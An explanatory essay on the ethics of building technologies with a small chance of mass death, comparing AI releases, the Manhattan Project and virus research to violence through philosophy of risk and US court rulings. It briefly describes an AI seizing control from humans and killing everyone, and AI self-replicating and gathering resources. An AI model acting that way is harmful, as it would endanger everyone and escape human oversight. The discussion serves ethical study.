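# Non-violence norms and technologies with a small chance of causing mass death

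## The question and the argument behind it

Some people hold that whoever builds a technology with a small but real chance of killing very many people commits a wrong comparable to violence, even if the disaster never happens. Others reply that a risk is not an attack, that large enough benefits can justify it, or that one builder's restraint changes nothing when others will build anyway. The dispute covers nuclear weapons, laboratory work on dangerous pathogens and advanced AI, where it is now most active. It is partly about the ethics of risk, specifically when one person may expose another to danger, and partly about a much older question of whether some acts are wrong regardless of the good they do.

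The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives a small-scale analogy. A passenger is in the back of a taxi with their two closest family members. The bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether they should try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% probability of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Häggström takes it as obvious that a sane passenger would say no, and it is hard to disagree.

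He then turns to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release a new language model, GPT-5. Like the jump, the release had a benign purpose, which was to give many millions of customers a useful product. Häggström thinks the release, like the jump, also risked harm far greater than the hoped-for benefit, because it could result in an AI both able and inclined to take control of the world from humans, and possibly to kill everyone. Neither man wants the disaster, and both would die in it.

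The cases also differ in that Häggström stipulates the 1%, whereas nobody has a reliable figure for the release of a new AI model. The AI case puts eight billion lives at risk instead of four, but the good the model might do is also far greater than the five minutes at stake in the taxi. And the driver asks permission, while Altman has asked few or none of the people whose lives are at risk. Häggström thinks these differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. The missing permission surely supports this, but the other differences seem less one-sided than he makes them. An unknown probability may be far below 1% as well as far above it, and on most views a larger benefit is a reason in favour of taking a risk. The taxi case also has no rival drivers who would make the jump if this one refused.

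OpenAI released GPT-5 that same month, and no catastrophe followed. That doesn't show the release was acceptable. Most people would think badly of a taxi driver who jumped a gap without asking, even if the taxi landed safely and nobody was hurt. Philosophers use the term "pure risk" for a risk that one person imposes on others and that never turns into harm.

Decisions of this sort are older than AI. During the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, physicists worried that a detonation might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most of them thought this very unlikely. Three of them studied the problem more closely and agreed, but they ended their report, dated 1946, by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". The project had already exploded its first bomb in the Trinity test of July 1945. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023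 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet capable of replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, but added that "further research is needed".

In 2026 people inside the AI companies began to make the charge in public. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading developer, in September, and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quoted a departing employee's accusation that AI companies are "gambling with our lives". Down To Earth reports that hundreds of AI employees had called for a slowdown in July, and that development continues although the companies' leaders acknowledge a risk of extinction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had complained in February, in remarks that Fortune (2026) reprinted, that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth".

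### Probability and expected value

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely something is. A fair coin, for example, lands heads with probability 0.5. If a component has failed often enough, engineers can calculate its probability of failure fairly accurately from those failures, but for a new type of component they have only experts' estimates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes decisions "under risk", where the probabilities are available, from decisions "under uncertainty", where they are missing or known only roughly (somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4, say), and classes nearly all real decisions as the second kind. A first atomic bomb or a new AI model is an extreme case of uncertainty because there are no earlier failures to count.

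The same entry gives the example of someone who does not know whether a grass snake is poisonous. She is uncertain, but in everyday speech she runs no risk of poisoning, because grass snakes have no poison. By that standard, the Trinity test carried no risk of igniting the atmosphere, because physicists now know that it was impossible. But a builder has to decide before anyone knows, so the standard for judging a builder must be the probability given the evidence available at the time. By that standard, the people in charge of Trinity did take a chance with everyone's life.

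"Risk" can also mean the probability of an outcome multiplied by its severity. Many risk analysts have used the word this way since an influential study of reactor safety in 1975. This is a form of expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In the taxi, the expected gain is 0.99 × 5 minutes, or just under five minutes. For a passenger with forty years left to live, or about 21 million minutes, the expected loss is 1% of that, or roughly 146 days.

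When severity is measured in lives, multiplying it by probability gives expected deaths. A jump with a 0.01 probability of a crash that kills four people has 0.04 expected deaths. A hundred such jumps would on average lead to one crash and four deaths. Häggström applies the same calculation to the whole of humanity and gets alarming totals from minute probabilities, though he doubts how far one should trust them.

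### Judging by results and judging by rules

Suppose a surgeon has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save all five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) uses this stock case, called Transplant, to contrast two families of moral theory. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, so if killing the healthy patient has no further effects, they must require it. Deontologists judge acts by whether they conform to moral rules, and their rule against killing the innocent forbids the operation even though it would save more lives. The contrast is less sharp than it appears in Transplant, because some consequentialists also forbid the operation. They judge general rules or character traits by their results, instead of single acts.

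In moral philosophy, a constraint is a rule that forbids an act even when the act would have the better result. Forum writers on AI often call it a "deontological bar". The usual example is the rule against killing, which forbids a person to kill one innocent even when this is the only way to stop other people from murdering several. Rawling, in *Deontology*, uses this case to distinguish deontologists from consequentialists. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, contrast Roman Catholic moral theology, which has traditionally forbidden all intentional killing of the innocent, with deontologists who allow breaking a constraint when nothing else will avert a catastrophe. Rawling calls the second kind of constraint a threshold constraint, because it holds only up to a certain point.

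A pro tanto wrong is weaker than either. An act is pro tanto wrong (Latin for "to that extent") if there is a reason against it, which other reasons may outweigh. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend for lunch to drive an injured stranger to hospital has done something pro tanto wrong but has acted well overall. Any weightier reason is enough to override a pro tanto wrong, whereas a threshold constraint can be overridden only by an enormous surplus of good.

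Häggström's passenger can refuse the jump without appealing to any constraint, because its expected harm far outweighs its expected benefit. The case therefore can't distinguish judging by expected results alone from accepting a constraint against gambling with other people's lives. The two would differ if the taxi carried an antivenom that would save ten strangers if it crossed in time, and the driver jumped without asking. The expected gain would then be 9.9 lives, against 0.04 expected deaths. Someone who looks only at results would approve of the jump, while someone who accepts the constraint may still object that the driver had no right to risk the passengers' lives. The claim about building dangerous technologies has distinctive force in cases like this one, where the expected results favour going ahead.

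### The argument

With these terms in place, the argument takes four lines:

1. A norm forbids violence against innocent people, and ordinary benefits do not override it.
2. Imposing a serious chance of death on people without their agreement falls under that norm, or under the reasons for it.
3. Building certain technologies imposes such a chance.
4. So building them is a wrong comparable to violence.

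Almost everyone grants premise 1, partly because the word "ordinary" makes it a weak claim. Absolutists and believers in thresholds can both accept it, and so can many people who care only about results, as the blogger Scott Alexander explains in *What Deontological Bars?* He gives two reasons never to assassinate bad elected leaders, even though their policies can kill many thousands of people and killing one of them might seem to save lives overall. First, the would-be assassin is probably wrong about the consequences. Second, even one who is right should know that far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than really are, so the only stable arrangement is for all of them, including the gifted, not to act on their forecasts.

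These reasons matter because premise 2 appeals to "the reasons for" the norm as well as to the norm itself. A distrust of people who are sure that their own dangerous act will turn out well seems to carry over quite naturally to a builder who is sure that their product will save more lives than it endangers. (Alexander does not take it that far. He ends up thinking that people who support the more careful AI companies break no such rule at present.)

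Most philosophers would object first to premise 2. One common version of deontology, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, forbids intending an evil, either as an end or as a means. Intending a death is quite different from risking one, and the taxi driver intends only to reach the other side. Another version forbids causing a death by one's own action, and if the car lands safely, the driver has caused no death. On either version, the norm against violence, read strictly, seems not to cover pure risks at all, so the premise has to rely on its second half.

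The premise must also not forbid too much. The forum essay *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* points out that people often do things that might kill others, such as driving, and hardly anyone thinks this breaks the rule against killing. The premise therefore covers only a "serious" chance of death and only people who have not agreed to the risk. Both qualifications will need defending. Pedestrians, for example, have not agreed to the risk from drivers either.

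Premise 3 is a factual claim that may be true of some technologies and false of others. Estimates for AI differ widely. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks). He told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median view in a survey of AI researchers was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks that fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises the practice of attaching numbers to AI doom, although it agrees that AI brings real dangers as a tool in the wrong hands. A reader who sides with the sceptics can accept premises 1 and 2 but deny that they apply to AI.

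Down To Earth reports three defences from the builders, which challenge different parts of the argument. The first is that the benefits outweigh the risks, which implies that these benefits are not ordinary ones. Nicholas Decker makes an extreme version of this case in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that people should worry less about extinction than they do because everyone now alive will die anyway and only advanced AI could plausibly prevent that. The second defence is that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without first building it, so some of the danger is necessary to reduce it later. The third is that builders are in a race. If a rival would build the same thing next year, it is unclear how much of the chance this particular builder "imposes", which casts doubt on premise 3 for reasons unrelated to computer science.

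### What "comparable to violence" may mean

Häggström himself makes a weaker claim than line 4. He calls it "morally impermissible" to build ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it will not kill everyone, but many impermissible acts are nothing like violence. How much further line 4 goes depends on the word "comparable", which could mean at least four things.

One view is that building the technology is itself violence. Russell's image makes this tempting, because a man who spins a revolver with one bullet in it, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger has done something violent even if the chamber is empty. But "violent" sounds like the wrong word for the taxi driver who jumps the bridge without asking, though he has also exposed people to death. The odds don't explain the difference. A revolver with a hundred chambers would carry the same 1% risk as the taxi, and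 pulling the trigger would seem just as violent as before.

Another claim is that building such a technology is as bad as violence, whether or not it counts as violence. A slap is violence but is usually a minor wrong. An official who steals a hospital's medicine fund, so that patients die, does something far worse without physically attacking anyone. Someone could therefore deny that building the technology is violence and still consider it worse than most violence.

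The point may instead be firmness, meaning that morality forbids building the technology as strictly as it forbids violence, even when the good results would outweigh the bad. A rule can be this strict without the wrong it forbids being grave. Alexander thinks he should not spread misinformation on his blog even to steer money to a very effective charity, though nobody would consider doing so as bad as murder. Conversely, a consequentialist could rate a release as equal to a massacre in expected deaths and still approve of it because it is expected to save more lives than it takes.

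Another claim is that building permits the same responses as violence. People may generally use force against an attacker when nothing milder will stop him, and if builders count as attackers, the same permission might seem to cover them. This claim does not follow from any of the others. Alexander's bad leader may do more harm than any murderer, and the rule against assassinating him stands. So a person can think that building is graver than most violence, want it banned as firmly as murder, and still hold that nobody may hurt a builder. A right to interfere also does not depend on calling the act violent. The passenger in the back seat may surely grab the handbrake before the taxi reaches the gap, without first deciding what kind of wrong the driver is about to do. Grabbing a handbrake is also much milder than attacking a man's home, as someone did with Sam Altman's in April 2026.

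## What violence is, and whether creating a risk can count as violence

Whether building a dangerous technology is violence depends on what violence is, which philosophers disagree about. Bufacchi (2005), in *Two Concepts of Violence*, divides them into those who see violence as an act of force and those who see it as a violation. The first group mostly reserves the word for attacks, while the second often applies it to harms that have no attacker.

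In *Violence*, C. A. J. Coady (1998) begins with undisputed cases such as knife attacks, savage beatings, bombings and torture. He then adopts a dictionary definition, "the exercise of physical force so as to inflict injury" on people or damage on property, and widens it slightly to include psychological force, as when a parent humiliates a vulnerable child to the point of collapse. On his account, violence always involves "the intentional infliction of injury or damage", but it is not always wrong. For example, Coady thinks a police marksman in Melbourne in 1994 was right to use violence when he shot dead a man who had killed two strangers and was still firing at passing motorists.

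In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969), the Norwegian sociologist Galtung rejected definitions of this kind because too many terrible societies would count as peaceful under them. For Galtung, violence is present when people are under influences such that "their actual somatic and mental realizations are below their potential realizations", meaning that their bodies or minds are worse off than they could have been. On this definition, a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was not violence, because it was probably unavoidable, but the same death today is violence, given all the world's medical resources, even if no particular person caused it. Galtung calls violence that no particular person causes "structural". Coady objects that treating every bad thing as violence is confusing and encourages people to think all social evils have one solution. Better gun control, for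 example, might reduce violence in the United States without changing poverty.

Bufacchi's definition falls between these two. *Violence and social justice* (Tronto 2010) reviews the 2007 book in which he set it out. Bufacchi defines an act of violence as "a violation of the integrity of the subject or object that suffers the violence", where "integrity" means being whole or intact. The violation may be intentional or merely foreseeable, and may result from an action or an omission. Bufacchi agrees with Coady that Galtung's notion is too broad, and would rather call exploitation "exploitation" than "violence". But he drops Coady's requirement that someone intend the injury.

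### Four cases

The differences between the three definitions matter most when nobody means any harm. The table gives the verdicts they seem to imply in four cases. In the first, a man punches a stranger. In the second, a drunk driver gets home without hitting anyone. In the third, a factory leaks poison into a river and people downstream fall ill. The managers knew about the leak but wished nobody harm. In the fourth, a laboratory studies a virus that has a small chance of escaping and starting a pandemic, but so far it has not escaped.

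| Case | Coady | Galtung | Bufacchi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punch | Violence | Violence | Violence |
| Drunk driver who hits no one | Not violence | At most "latent" violence | Not violence |
| Factory that leaks poison | Not violence | Violence, if avoidable | Violence, if the illness was foreseeable |
| Laboratory, no escape so far | Not violence | At most "latent" violence | Not violence |

As one would expect, the factory counts as violence under some definitions and not others. The driver and the laboratory are more surprising, because even the wide definitions do not easily cover a pure risk. Galtung writes that his definition is "entirely located on the consequence side". It depends on what happened to the victims rather than what people intended, and a pure risk has no victims in that sense. Bufacchi's definition likewise requires that the act damage someone's integrity, and a drunk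 driver who hits no one has not done that.

Galtung calls violence that has not happened "yet might easily come about" "latent" violence. His example is a society so tense that a small provocation would set off widespread killing. Two nuclear powers in a crisis would fit this description well. A drunk driver might fit it too, since one small swerve would be enough to kill someone. But a well-run laboratory with, say, a one in ten thousand chance of a leak each year does not, because a pandemic would not come about easily. Galtung's word "easily" therefore seems to exclude the small chances of enormous harm that the claim about dangerous technologies concerns.

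He also thinks that nuclear tests that hurt no one may still amount to psychological violence, because they threaten people and so restrict what those people can do. The threat works because other countries know about the tests and change their behaviour. A virology laboratory isn't trying to frighten anyone, and most of the people it endangers have never heard of it. So this argument applies much better to nuclear weapons than to pathogen research or AI.

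If the virus did escape, and the escape was foreseeable, the laboratory would have committed violence on Bufacchi's account. But it is unclear how likely an outcome must be to count as foreseeable. A director who puts the chance of a pandemic at one in a thousand can foresee that one is possible and still fully expect that none will happen. The verdict would also depend on luck. If two laboratories did the same work with the same precautions and the virus escaped from only one, only that one would have committed violence. Premise 2 of the argument is about imposing a chance of death, so assessing it requires a verdict that doesn't depend on the outcome.

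### The drunk driver and the poisoner

In *The Concept of Violence in International Theory* (2017), the political theorist Christopher Finlay discusses the drunk driver and defends a narrow definition of violence that requires two intentions. A violent agent intends to inflict destructive harm and chooses a technique meant to stop the target from escaping or defending themselves. A punch does this partly by being fast. Secret poison does it even better, because the victim may not learn of the danger until it is too late to act. Finlay's definition therefore includes slow poisoning, which he says Coady's has to leave out.

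The drunk driver has neither intention. Finlay blames him anyway, because the driver knows (or ought to know) that he is putting others at an unacceptable risk without a good enough reason. Finlay thinks the driver is culpable even if he hits nobody, though less so. He judges the rebels in Tripoli who celebrated victory in 2011 by firing their guns into the air the same way. He calls this "callous recklessness", and thinks it feels like violence mainly because a gun is a tool for violence and people transfer the name from the tool to the act.

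This may partly explain why the revolver in Stuart Russell's image of Russian roulette seems violent while jumping the bridge in a taxi does not. A revolver, unlike a taxi, is made for attacking people. Another difference is that the man with the revolver points it at someone in particular, which the rebels did not do. If Finlay is right, people should find it more natural to call a nuclear weapons programme violent than a virus laboratory or an AI company, even if all three carried the same risk.

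A fast-spreading virus or a hostile superintelligence might leave its victims no time to defend themselves, just as secret poison does. The poisoner chooses poison for that reason, whereas the builder would much prefer that people could respond. Under Finlay's definition, this difference determines whether the act is violence, though it makes little difference to how helpless the victims are.

Bufacchi and Finlay disagree about whether causing harm that you foresee but don't intend is violence against the people harmed. Their example is a group of Irish nationalists who dynamited a prison wall to free two prisoners and killed some people living nearby. Bufacchi calls this violence against the neighbours because the deaths were foreseeable. Finlay replies that blowing up the wall was already an act of violence, so the neighbours died as a result of violence without being its targets. He adds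 a case where rescuers use dynamite to free explorers trapped in a cave, knowing it will destroy a nearby house whose owners have not agreed. Few people would call this violence against the owners, so he concludes that foreseeing harm isn't enough to make it violence.

But the rescuers are destroying a building to save lives, and people may refuse to call that violence because it is so clearly justified. They would refuse less readily if the explosion had a good chance of killing the family inside the house.

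### "Crimes of violence" in American courts

American judges have had to decide similar questions because several federal laws provide for longer prison sentences, or deportation, for a "crime of violence" or a "violent felony". Congress typically defined these terms in two clauses. A force clause covers crimes that have as an element the use, attempted use or threatened use of physical force against another person. A risk clause covered certain other crimes because of the danger they create. Judges generally apply the clauses to the legal definition of the crime, not to what the defendant did.

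In *Leocal v. Ashcroft* (2004), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a drunk-driving offence like Florida's, which requires no proof of anything worse than negligence, is not a crime of violence. Josue Leocal, a Haitian citizen living lawfully in Florida, had driven drunk and injured two people in a crash, and the government tried to deport him on the ground that this was a crime of violence. The Court reasoned that a person who pushes someone uses force against them, but a person who stumbles and falls into someone does not.

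The risk clause didn't cover Leocal's crime either, because it required a risk that the offender would use force, not just a risk that someone would get hurt. The Court's example was burglary, since a burglar may end up attacking whoever is at home. A virus laboratory is like the drunk driver, because it risks an accident. An AI company is a harder case because the disaster that people fear from superintelligence is something like an attack, although the attacker would be the machine and not the builder.

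*Begay v. United States* (2008) concerned a law that sets a minimum sentence of fifteen years for people who possess a gun illegally after three violent felonies. The law's definition of a violent felony included burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, and conduct that "otherwise" presents "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Larry Begay had a dozen convictions for drunk driving. The Court assumed that drunk driving carries such a risk, but held that it was not a violent felony under the law because the named crimes typically involve purposeful, violent and aggressive conduct. The majority warned that a broader reading might cover reckless polluters, who resemble the factory managers above.

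The ruling shows that conduct can be dangerous without being violent. It is little help in judging whether violent conduct is worse, because the majority was trying to predict who would later shoot someone. A drunk driver may care too little about other people's lives and still be unlikely to aim a gun at anyone.

Seven years later, in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down the same risk clause as unconstitutionally vague. Judges had to imagine the "ordinary case" of a crime and decide whether it was dangerous enough to count, with little guidance on how to estimate the danger or how much was required. The Court said that laws applying a phrase like "substantial risk" to what someone actually did are generally acceptable, so it was not rejecting risk as a legal standard.

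Premise 2 refers to a "serious" chance of death, so it has both problems that troubled the Court. Someone has to estimate the chance and decide how much is too much. A moral rule doesn't need to be as precise as a criminal statute, but it will do little to restrain builders if each can decide privately that their own risk isn't serious.

The Court struck down two similar risk clauses in 2018 and 2019, so later cases depended on the force clauses. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), five justices concluded that a reckless assault, in which the offender consciously disregards a substantial risk of hurting someone, does not count under the force clause. Four of them thought the word "against" requires a person to direct force at someone. On their reading, a commuter who runs a red light because he is late and hits a pedestrian has not directed force at the pedestrian. Justice Thomas agreed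 with the result because he thought "use of physical force" covers only intentional harm. The four dissenters thought reckless offenders do use force against the people they injure.

*Borden* is the closest of these cases to the builder who knows the danger and goes ahead, and it weighs against calling that builder violent. But it was decided by one vote, and the four justices who relied on "against" left open whether extreme recklessness, which some states place between ordinary recklessness and knowledge, might count. Risking the lives of everyone on Earth would be a strong candidate for extreme recklessness.

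In *Delligatti v. United States* (2025), seven justices held that knowingly or intentionally causing injury or death always involves the use of force, even when the offender causes it by failing to act. Justice Gorsuch dissented, arguing that a lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown may be a bad man but has not used force. Under the majority's reasoning, if a factory manager knows that a leak will kill people downstream and has a legal duty to stop it, letting it run could count as force against them. A laboratory director who knows only that there is a small chance of a leak is in a different position, because she does not know that anyone will die.

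These rulings interpret a few phrases that Congress wrote, mostly to decide who should get a longer sentence. Congress could have defined "violence" differently, and the states punish much reckless conduct under other names. Still, the cases show that a legal system can take a risk very seriously without calling it violence, and that its judges find it hard to say what counts as violence once they no longer require an intention to harm.

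### Building AI as aggression

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a forum essay from 2023, is the most direct attempt to put AI in the same class as an attack. It argues that the average person might see building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work, as a hostile act at all times. The first reason it gives is the risk of extinction, because people may bet their own lives on a scheme to get rich, but not other people's. The second reason applies even if the AI is "aligned", meaning that it does what its creator wants, because it would then spread its creator's values through the whole world, including to people who hate them. The essay predicts that people and states who feel threatened in this way may use extreme measures to stop AGI.

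The author uses a story about eye surgery to answer the reply that everyone would benefit if the bet paid off. In the story, someone grabs a short-sighted man in a dark alley, drugs him and corrects his vision while he is unconscious. Even if the operation goes perfectly, the attacker has harmed the man by taking away his ability to choose for himself.

Much of the story's persuasive force comes from the attack in the alley. Grabbing and drugging a man is violent on any of the definitions above, whatever happens to his eyes, but AI companies do not grab anyone. A closer comparison would be a well-meaning chemist who secretly adds an untested eyesight drug to the water supply. Most people would be furious with the chemist too, so the point about choice still holds, but they would probably call the chemist "reckless" or "arrogant" before "violent".

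One commenter below the essay objected that its basic argument would also condemn industrialisation, or any technology that changes the world. He granted that industrialisation might in some sense be an act of aggression, but thought that a policy of treating it as one might have done more harm than good. He said that technological progress has greatly improved human life, and he valued a society in which people may build and sell things as long as they obey the law. The essay's author answered that ordinary tools still depend on many people working together, and those people can refuse. Soldiers can mutiny, for example, but an army of aligned AIs would obey its owner.

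The industrialisation reply works well against the essay's second reason. Railways and factories also overturned the lives of people who had no say, and few would now call their inventors aggressors. The reply works less well against the first reason, because the builders of early steam engines had no grounds to think their machines might kill everyone. The commenter explicitly set aside the dangers of misaligned AI.

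Another commenter argued that inventors are not attackers. In the commenter's view, Marie Curie was not to blame for the atomic bomb, nor the Wright brothers for bombs later dropped from aircraft, and anyone who builds an army of robots to force their values on others is responsible for that aggression. When the essay's author brought up the Manhattan Project, whose scientists could hardly deny a connection to Hiroshima, the commenter partly conceded and compared the inventor of AGI to the inventor of nuclear fission, which had two obvious uses from the start.

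This defence depends on someone else later choosing to use the invention to do harm. It covers the Wright brothers because pilots decided to drop the bombs. If a virus escapes through a faulty seal, or an AI attacks people against its builder's wishes, there is no later human attacker to blame. That does not make the builder an attacker, but the builder cannot pass on responsibility as easily as the Wright brothers can.

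### How much depends on the word

If a narrow definition is right, building a risky technology for a peaceful purpose is not violence, and premise 2 has to rest on the reasons against violence. Some of those reasons apply poorly to builders. Coady thinks people have a special fear of harm directed at them in particular, but laboratories and AI companies do not aim to harm anyone. Other reasons apply better. Coady also warns that even justified violence carries a danger of misjudgement, and builders can misjudge a risk just as badly. Tronto reports that Bufacchi locates the wrong of violence in the humiliation, vulnerability and powerlessness of having one's integrity violated. People who learn that a company is risking their lives may well feel vulnerable and powerless, although nobody has touched them.

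A wide definition makes the label "violence" easier to apply, at least once harm occurs, but calling an act violence then proves much less. Galtung's definition also counts deaths from a disease that the world could have cured. If Nicholas Decker is right that only advanced AI could save everyone now alive, then refusing to build it could be violence in Galtung's sense, and so could building it if it went wrong. Since the label could apply to both choices, it can't be used to decide between them.

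## Whether a risk wrongs people when no one is hurt

Bill finds Joe asleep and, just for fun, puts a revolver to his head and pulls the trigger. One of the six chambers holds a bullet, but the one Bill fires is empty, and Joe sleeps on. In *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, Maheshwari (2024) thinks most people would agree that Bill acts wrongly, wherever the bullet happened to be. She quotes Tom Parr and Adam Slavny, who write that people who take such risks "commit wrongs when they cast the dice", not just when the risk ends in harm.

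It is much harder to say why Bill's act is wrong. Joe was not injured, felt no fear and may never find out. The answer matters for premise 2. Most definitions of violence do not cover pure risks, so the premise has to rest on the reasons against violence. It looks fairly strong if Bill's act is wrong for the same reason as killing, but the link to violence is weak if the act is wrong only because Joe would have preferred otherwise. An explanation that works for Bill may also fail for a builder, who endangers billions of people at once and would die with them. Most of those people never hear of the risk.

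### Risk as a harm

The simplest answer is that Bill did harm Joe, because a risk of harm is itself a harm. This would be convenient if true because, as Bowen (2022) points out in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, many people think the state may restrict what a person does only to prevent harm to others, and most theories of self-defence allow force only in proportion to the harm it prevents. If the empty chamber did Joe no harm, it is harder to explain why a housemate may knock Bill down to stop him.

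The harm cannot be fear. If Joe learned the next morning what had happened, he might buy a lock or move out, but those harms would come later, if at all. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, agrees that a risk harms people when it frightens them, but she notes that this explanation leaves out a pedestrian who walks blindfolded in front of a reckless driver and notices nothing. Someone who greatly overestimates a danger may also suffer more from the overestimate than from the danger. Both points apply to AI. Some people are frightened of it, and their distress is a real harm, but a false alarm would distress them just as much, and many other people never think about it.

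The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein uses people's preferences to argue that exposing them to a risk is itself a harm. Suppose Bill flies passengers in a plane whose engine he has neglected to repair. More people die on defective planes than on sound ones, and the passengers would prefer a sound one. In her view, Bill makes them worse off as soon as he exposes them to this risk, and a safe landing does not undo the harm.

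Maheshwari objects that some of the people on board may have no such preference. A newborn baby has no preference about the risk, and a thrill-seeker might enjoy the danger, but Bill seems to wrong them both. She also finds it odd that the harm would depend on how someone describes the risk, since a stab wound hurts just as much under any description. Suppose half of all people who fly on defective planes die, but only 5% of people who fly on Thursdays do. If a passenger on a defective plane on a Thursday objects to a 50% risk of death, the flight frustrates this preference under the first description but not under the second.

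Bowen asks why anyone would object to a risk for its own sake. He gives the example of Dan, who wants snow in the mountains so that he can ski. It snows, but Dan never goes skiing, so the snow does him no good. Similarly, Joe wants to avoid risk because he wants to avoid being shot, and nobody shot him, so the risk did him no harm. This seems a serious problem for Finkelstein. Zhou still defends the preference view in *Undesirably risky affairs*, but admits that it is "widely unpopular".

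The view is harder to accept when the risk covers everyone on Earth. On this view, releasing a dangerous AI would harm people who dislike the gamble but not babies or neighbours who welcome it, even though the disaster would kill them all. The builder, who prefers to go ahead, would not be harmed either. And acting against someone's preferences is often only a minor wrong, so the view does little to show that pure risking is as serious as violence.

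John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, compares imposing a risk to laying a trap. The trap takes away a previously safe path even if nobody steps in it. Oberdiek thinks people need enough acceptable options to direct their own lives, so someone who removes safe options harms them.

Oberdiek's account fits the case of the trap better than the case of Joe. Bowen asks which option a sleeping person loses. Bill might have ended all of Joe's future choices, but he left them intact. Maheshwari adds that the account relies on the possibility of harm, not its probability, so a trap that works half the time would reduce a person's autonomy no more than one that works once in two hundred times. The account also cannot explain why it is wrong to lay a trap in front of a crawling baby, who does not yet direct her own life.

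Nobody can walk around a risk of extinction as they could a trap. But because the danger is the same whatever people choose, it leaves most of their choices as they were, and so need not destroy their autonomy even though no option is safe any more. A student deciding between medicine and law still has the same two careers to compare, even if both are now slightly less likely to last. Oberdiek's account may better support the complaint that a technology's builders decide the future for everyone else, which is partly a complaint about consent. Deciding the future for others can be a serious wrong, but it is not much like attacking them.

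### Whether a risk can touch anyone's interests

In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe objects more generally that a risk cannot by itself be a harm, because it cannot by itself set back a person's legitimate interests, which is how his opponents define harm. In one of his cases, Beth aims a six-shooter at Adam, who doesn't know she is there. She reasonably believes that she has loaded one bullet, but it is a blank. She therefore thinks she has a one in six chance of killing him, when the real chance is zero. The risk exists only in her mind, so it cannot have harmed Adam, but she has clearly wronged him.

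People who think that risks are harms, such as Finkelstein, might find their view easier to defend for risks that exist outside anyone's mind. To test this, Rowe imagines that Beth has a lottery machine with twenty balls, which fires a gun at Adam if ball 13 comes out. Rowe asks when the harm would begin. There is no risk before Beth starts the machine, and the outcome is settled once a ball has come out, so the harm would have to begin while the balls are tumbling. But suppose someone could predict perfectly that ball 13 would not come out. A guardian who knew this and cared only about Adam's interests would pay nothing to stop the machine. If the risk were itself a harm, the guardian should be willing to pay something.

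In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefánsson replies that Rowe has the wrong idea of probability. Stefánsson takes an objective probability to be the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who knows as much about the relevant facts as can be known. If a perfect prediction is possible, the probability of ball 13 was zero and Adam was never at risk, so the case cannot show that real risks are harmless. Stefánsson compares risk to temperature. A very hot day can make running unsafe whether or not the runner has looked at a thermometer, and an undetected heart condition might likewise set back a person's interest in safety.

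This reply preserves the idea that risks can be harms, but it may leave very few risks. If an ideal reasoner could work out from the spin where the revolver's cylinder would stop, Joe was never at risk either. Similarly, an ideal reasoner would have put the probability of the Trinity test igniting the atmosphere at zero, so on this view the test harmed nobody in that respect. Anyone who wants to judge builders by the evidence they had will need another way to explain why the risk wronged people.

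### When the disaster does happen

These views also seem to count too much harm when the risk turns into harm. Bowen imagines two victims who get the same electric shock, one after a 50% chance of it and the other after a 25% chance. If the shock counts as 100 units of harm, and the risk of it counts as 100 multiplied by its probability, the total is 150 for the first victim and 125 for the second. But surely they have suffered equally, just as two people struck by lightning would have, even if one strike had been more likely.

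Finkelstein answers that the actual harm absorbs the harm of the risk, so both victims suffer 100 units of harm in total. Bowen replies that this still leaves a problem, because the same shock now makes the two victims worse off by different amounts. Had the risks not materialized, the victims would have suffered 50 and 25 units of harm, so the shock adds 50 units for one and 75 for the other.

Maheshwari finds similar problems with the preference and autonomy views of how risk harms people. If the harm of a risk lies in a frustrated preference, and grows the longer the preference is frustrated, then a risk that injures someone within a minute does less of this harm than one that passes safely after an hour. On the autonomy view, a person caught in a trap and a person who only might have been caught have both lost safe options, which blurs a difference that most people think is very important.

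Adriana Placani argues in *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (2017) that a risk both wrongs and harms a person at least when someone imposes it intentionally and without that person's agreement. As Rowe describes her view, such an act sets back the victim's interest in dignity. This partly fits the case of Bill, who treats Joe's life as a toy. But Rowe points out that Beth insults Adam just as much when her gun holds only a blank, so the insult does not depend on any real risk. Bowen thinks the explanation is backwards, and that putting people at risk is disrespectful because we already owe it to them not to do so.

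Rowe concludes that imposing a risk can be wrong, but is less wrong because it is not itself a harm. That would count only slightly against the comparison with violence, because how much harm an act does is evidently a poor guide to how badly the person has behaved. A slap does harm Joe, but most people would think far worse of Bill for the revolver than for a slap.

### A right against risk

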